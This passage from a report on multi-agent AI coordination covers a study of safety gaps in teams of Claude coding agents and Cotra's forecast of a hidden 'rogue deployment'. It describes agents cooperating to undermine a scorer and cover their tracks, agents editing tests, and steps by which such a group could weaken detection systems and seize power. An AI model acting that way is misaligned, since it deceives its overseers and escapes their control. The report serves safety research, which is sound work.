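Anthropic's researchers nevertheless conclude that "Coordination doesn't naturally emerge from stronger intelligence nor alignment at the individual level." Every model they tested understood in the abstract that sources have their own incentives and that a consensus can be wrong, but the models didn't act on this unless prompted. Agents also have no equivalent of the reputations, courts and peer review that correct people when they trust too much or too little. More capable agents can also use force against their rivals more quickly, as the Mythos models did.

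The two positions are compatible, because Anthropic denies only that coordination follows automatically from general ability, not that it can improve with it. The results don't settle the matter, because the Claude models differ in training as well as ability, and a newer model may have had more practice working with other agents. A better test would train two versions of the same model, only one of them on teamwork, and compare both with a more capable model that had no such practice.

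The models also rank differently on different tests. Sonnet 5 was the only one that merged most of its work while sharing files, but the Sonnet models did much worse than Mythos 5 with the lying scout. This suggests that coordination isn't a single skill that grows with intelligence.

### When safety is nobody's job

*Aligning AI Teams* gives the best evidence that a better model doesn't reliably make a better team. The study ran two software projects with five Claude models, repeating each project about 30 times per setup. In one, agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and sending one home cost $500, but a missed case was fatal. The agents were supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to no more than $1,000.

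They could not do both. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, so catching 95% meant treating at least 27. Even a perfect program would cost

$$\frac{27 \times 4000 + 73 \times 500}{100} = 1445$$

dollars per patient. The agents had to decide how many cases to miss in order to save money. In the other project, a news recommender had to avoid misinformation but attract more views than any honest ranking could.

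A single agent did each project alone. In the team, a manager divided the program into eight modules and gave one to each of eight coders, who could not message each other. This table shows how much lower the teams' safety scores were:

| Model | Sepsis cases caught | Recommendations free of misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 points lower | 3 points lower |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 points lower | 12 to 17 points lower |
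| Opus 4.6 | 35 points lower | 12 to 17 points lower |
| Sonnet 4.6 | about 1 point lower | 12 to 17 points lower |
| Opus 4.1 | about 5 points lower | 12 to 17 points lower |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, had the largest gap on one project and the smallest on the other. A company therefore can't predict how safely a team will behave by testing the model alone, or even by testing a team on a different project. These gaps do not measure competence, because a team that missed more sepsis cases also saved more money and may have weighed the two goals differently.

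The researchers think the teams drifted toward that balance because of diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to each other. They had a model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the whole program, noticed that it harmed patients, and tried to fix it. Teams of Mythos Preview agents did all three less often than single agents. Each coder had finished its own module, and a coder that saw the whole program fail could regard fixing it as another agent's job.

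Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on sepsis. When the researchers controlled for testing, noticing and fixing, the difference shrank to four points. This suggests that the three behaviors explain 84% of the gap, but it is not proof, because runs that included testing may have differed in other ways. The model that read the transcripts also knew each run's final score, which may have biased its judgments, although it had to support them with quotations. On the recommender, the three behaviors consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

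The researchers then tried to close the gap. Reviews by other coders, dedicated reviewers or the manager did not reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for the whole program's safety did not reliably help either. A group chat helped somewhat on sepsis with Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, which slightly supports the view that more capable agents make better use of a chance to coordinate.

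Two remedies worked well together. In the first, the manager made one coder responsible for the safety of the finished program and let it change any file. In the second, the manager wrote down what a safe program had to do, and then divided the work. On the sepsis task, only the combination reliably brought teams back into the range of single agents. On the recommender task, the combination brought teams within a few points of single agents for every model except Opus 4.6, whose teams remained eight points behind.

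The safety lead helped mostly by getting agents to test and fix the whole program. The document seems to have made the coders more cautious within their own modules, but it hardly changed how often agents tested and fixed the whole program. An agent with the lead's authority might also have helped the textbook project, where many agents reported symptoms of a faulty definition but none repaired it.

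The pattern partly held in a third kind of work, writing proposals for consulting clients, some of whom wanted help with tasks such as evading sanctions. Opus 4.1 teams wrote less ethical proposals than single agents did, but teams with an independent ethics lead wrote more ethical ones than single agents. The gap between teams and single agents was smaller for most of the newer models. All five models came from Anthropic, so other companies' models may respond differently.

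### Training agents together, and running more of them

Developers could also train agents specifically to work in teams, rather than rely on gains in general ability to bring that skill. A 2026 job listing, Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Agents*, describes a team that is trying to make Claude coordinate with groups of other agents "at many different scales". It mentions better harnesses, infrastructure and finetuning, which is further training on particular tasks, and lists experience with large-scale reinforcement learning and multi-agent systems as an advantage. The listing doesn't show whether Anthropic has succeeded.

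Joint training could reward agents for the group's result. An agent would then gain from telling the others about a failed test, even if the failure was in another agent's module. Anthropic's researchers similarly call for training environments that put social pressure on agents, and for new institutions for agents to work in.

This kind of training has practical problems. If ten agents share one reward, the agent that introduced a bug gets as much as the agent that found it. Training therefore needs many projects to identify which behavior helped, but projects that last for days provide few examples. Agents may also learn habits that work only with their training partners, like the conventionally trained Overcooked players that played well with familiar partners but badly with new ones.

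Agents may also cooperate where nobody wants them to, as OpenAI's research model did after training of this kind, so a developer who rewards teamwork also has to teach agents when not to communicate with each other.

Larger groups become affordable when trained models cost less to run. Carlini's 16 agents cost just under $20,000. If prices fell tenfold, the same money would pay for 160 agents. More agents might not have helped with the kernel bug, though, and it would probably be better to spend some of the savings on testing and review. Lower prices would also reduce the cost of rereading context, the main extra expense for Vals AI's teams.

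Larger deployments also give agents more chances to form groups that nobody planned, as happened in July 2026.

### Cotra's six-month forecast

In late August 2026, Cotra, one of the three investigators of the Hugging Face attack, warned that agents might soon be able to run a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that keeps working inside an AI company without permission and hides from its staff. The argument has five steps:

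1. About six months before the report on the attack, the typical known case of cheating was a single agent that edited a test or opened an answer file. The attack involved more than 1,000 agents cooperating on long projects to undermine a scorer and cover their tracks.
2. Another jump of that size in scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness could make agents try very hard to keep a hidden deployment going.
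3. Abilities are improving so fast that leading agents will probably be capable of setting one up within six months.
4. Once established, such a group could recruit newer models and weaken the systems meant to detect it.
5. As the company hands over more of its work, the group could gain control of how it develops later models. If governments and armies also depend on those models by then, the group might be able to seize power.

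Only the third step has a date, and it concerns what agents could do, not what they will do. Cotra also wrote that, compared with the cheating of six months earlier, the attack felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. This describes how large the jump seemed, not the likelihood of a takeover.

The first step is the best documented, since the numbers of agents and messages are nearly certain, but a single jump is not enough to establish a trend. OpenAI had also trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate, so some of the change came from training choices that a company could make differently.

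One reader questioned whether "rogue agency" is the right term for agents that may only have been trying very hard to complete their tasks. This is a strong objection to the second step. Nearly all the agents in the investigators' sample apparently joined the attack at least partly to learn about the scorer, and an agent with that motive has little reason to stay once its test is over. Cotra answers that agents also helped their peers and the group when they had nothing to gain. Some did, although several of the volunteers already expected to fail. Training could also produce a motive that outlasts one test, if agents keep facing scorers they want to fool.

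Another reader listed ways an AI might take over, such as advanced nanotechnology, biological weapons or a sudden robot coup, and thought most would not be available within six months. After Cotra added an explanation, the discussion settled on a narrower reading that only the hidden deployment could happen that soon and any takeover would be gradual.

Others asked why OpenAI had not cut the test computers off from the internet and from each other. Better isolation would have prevented much of what happened, which is a good reason to doubt that such deployments are inevitable. But blocking the internet alone would not have removed the main message board, which was in an internal software repository. Companies also want agents that can share code and assign each other work, and staff who notice a problem may let it continue, as OpenAI's staff did in June.

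The evidence on coordination is another reason to doubt the third and fourth steps. The Hugging Face group lasted less than a week and spent much of that time on a false theory about the scorer. Agents in a hidden deployment would have to keep it going much longer while sending fewer visible messages, and they would rarely get clear feedback on whether the staff had noticed it. But the deployment might need only a few capable agents rather than hundreds, in which case their individual abilities would matter more than how well a large group coordinates.

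In January 2026, Cotra expected the longest time horizon to reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March this already seemed much too cautious, which is a reason to take the capability claim seriously. But time horizons measure performance on software tasks, and there is no comparable series of measurements of how well agents can hide from the people running them.

Models have continued to improve since August. METR (2026) considered Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development. (METR drafted this summary, and Anthropic could review and edit it.) Newsroom America mentions a heavily redacted METR study from November, which found that AI might be doubling the speed of AI progress at Anthropic. This is relevant to Cotra's fifth step, because a company that relies on agents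 for its research gives them more influence over the next model.

No confirmed case of a hidden deployment like the one Cotra described seems to have become public by early December 2026. The forecast's six months end around the end of February 2027, but not finding a case by then would not show the forecast was wrong. Agents might be able to sustain such a deployment but not attempt one, and a successful one would be hard to find.
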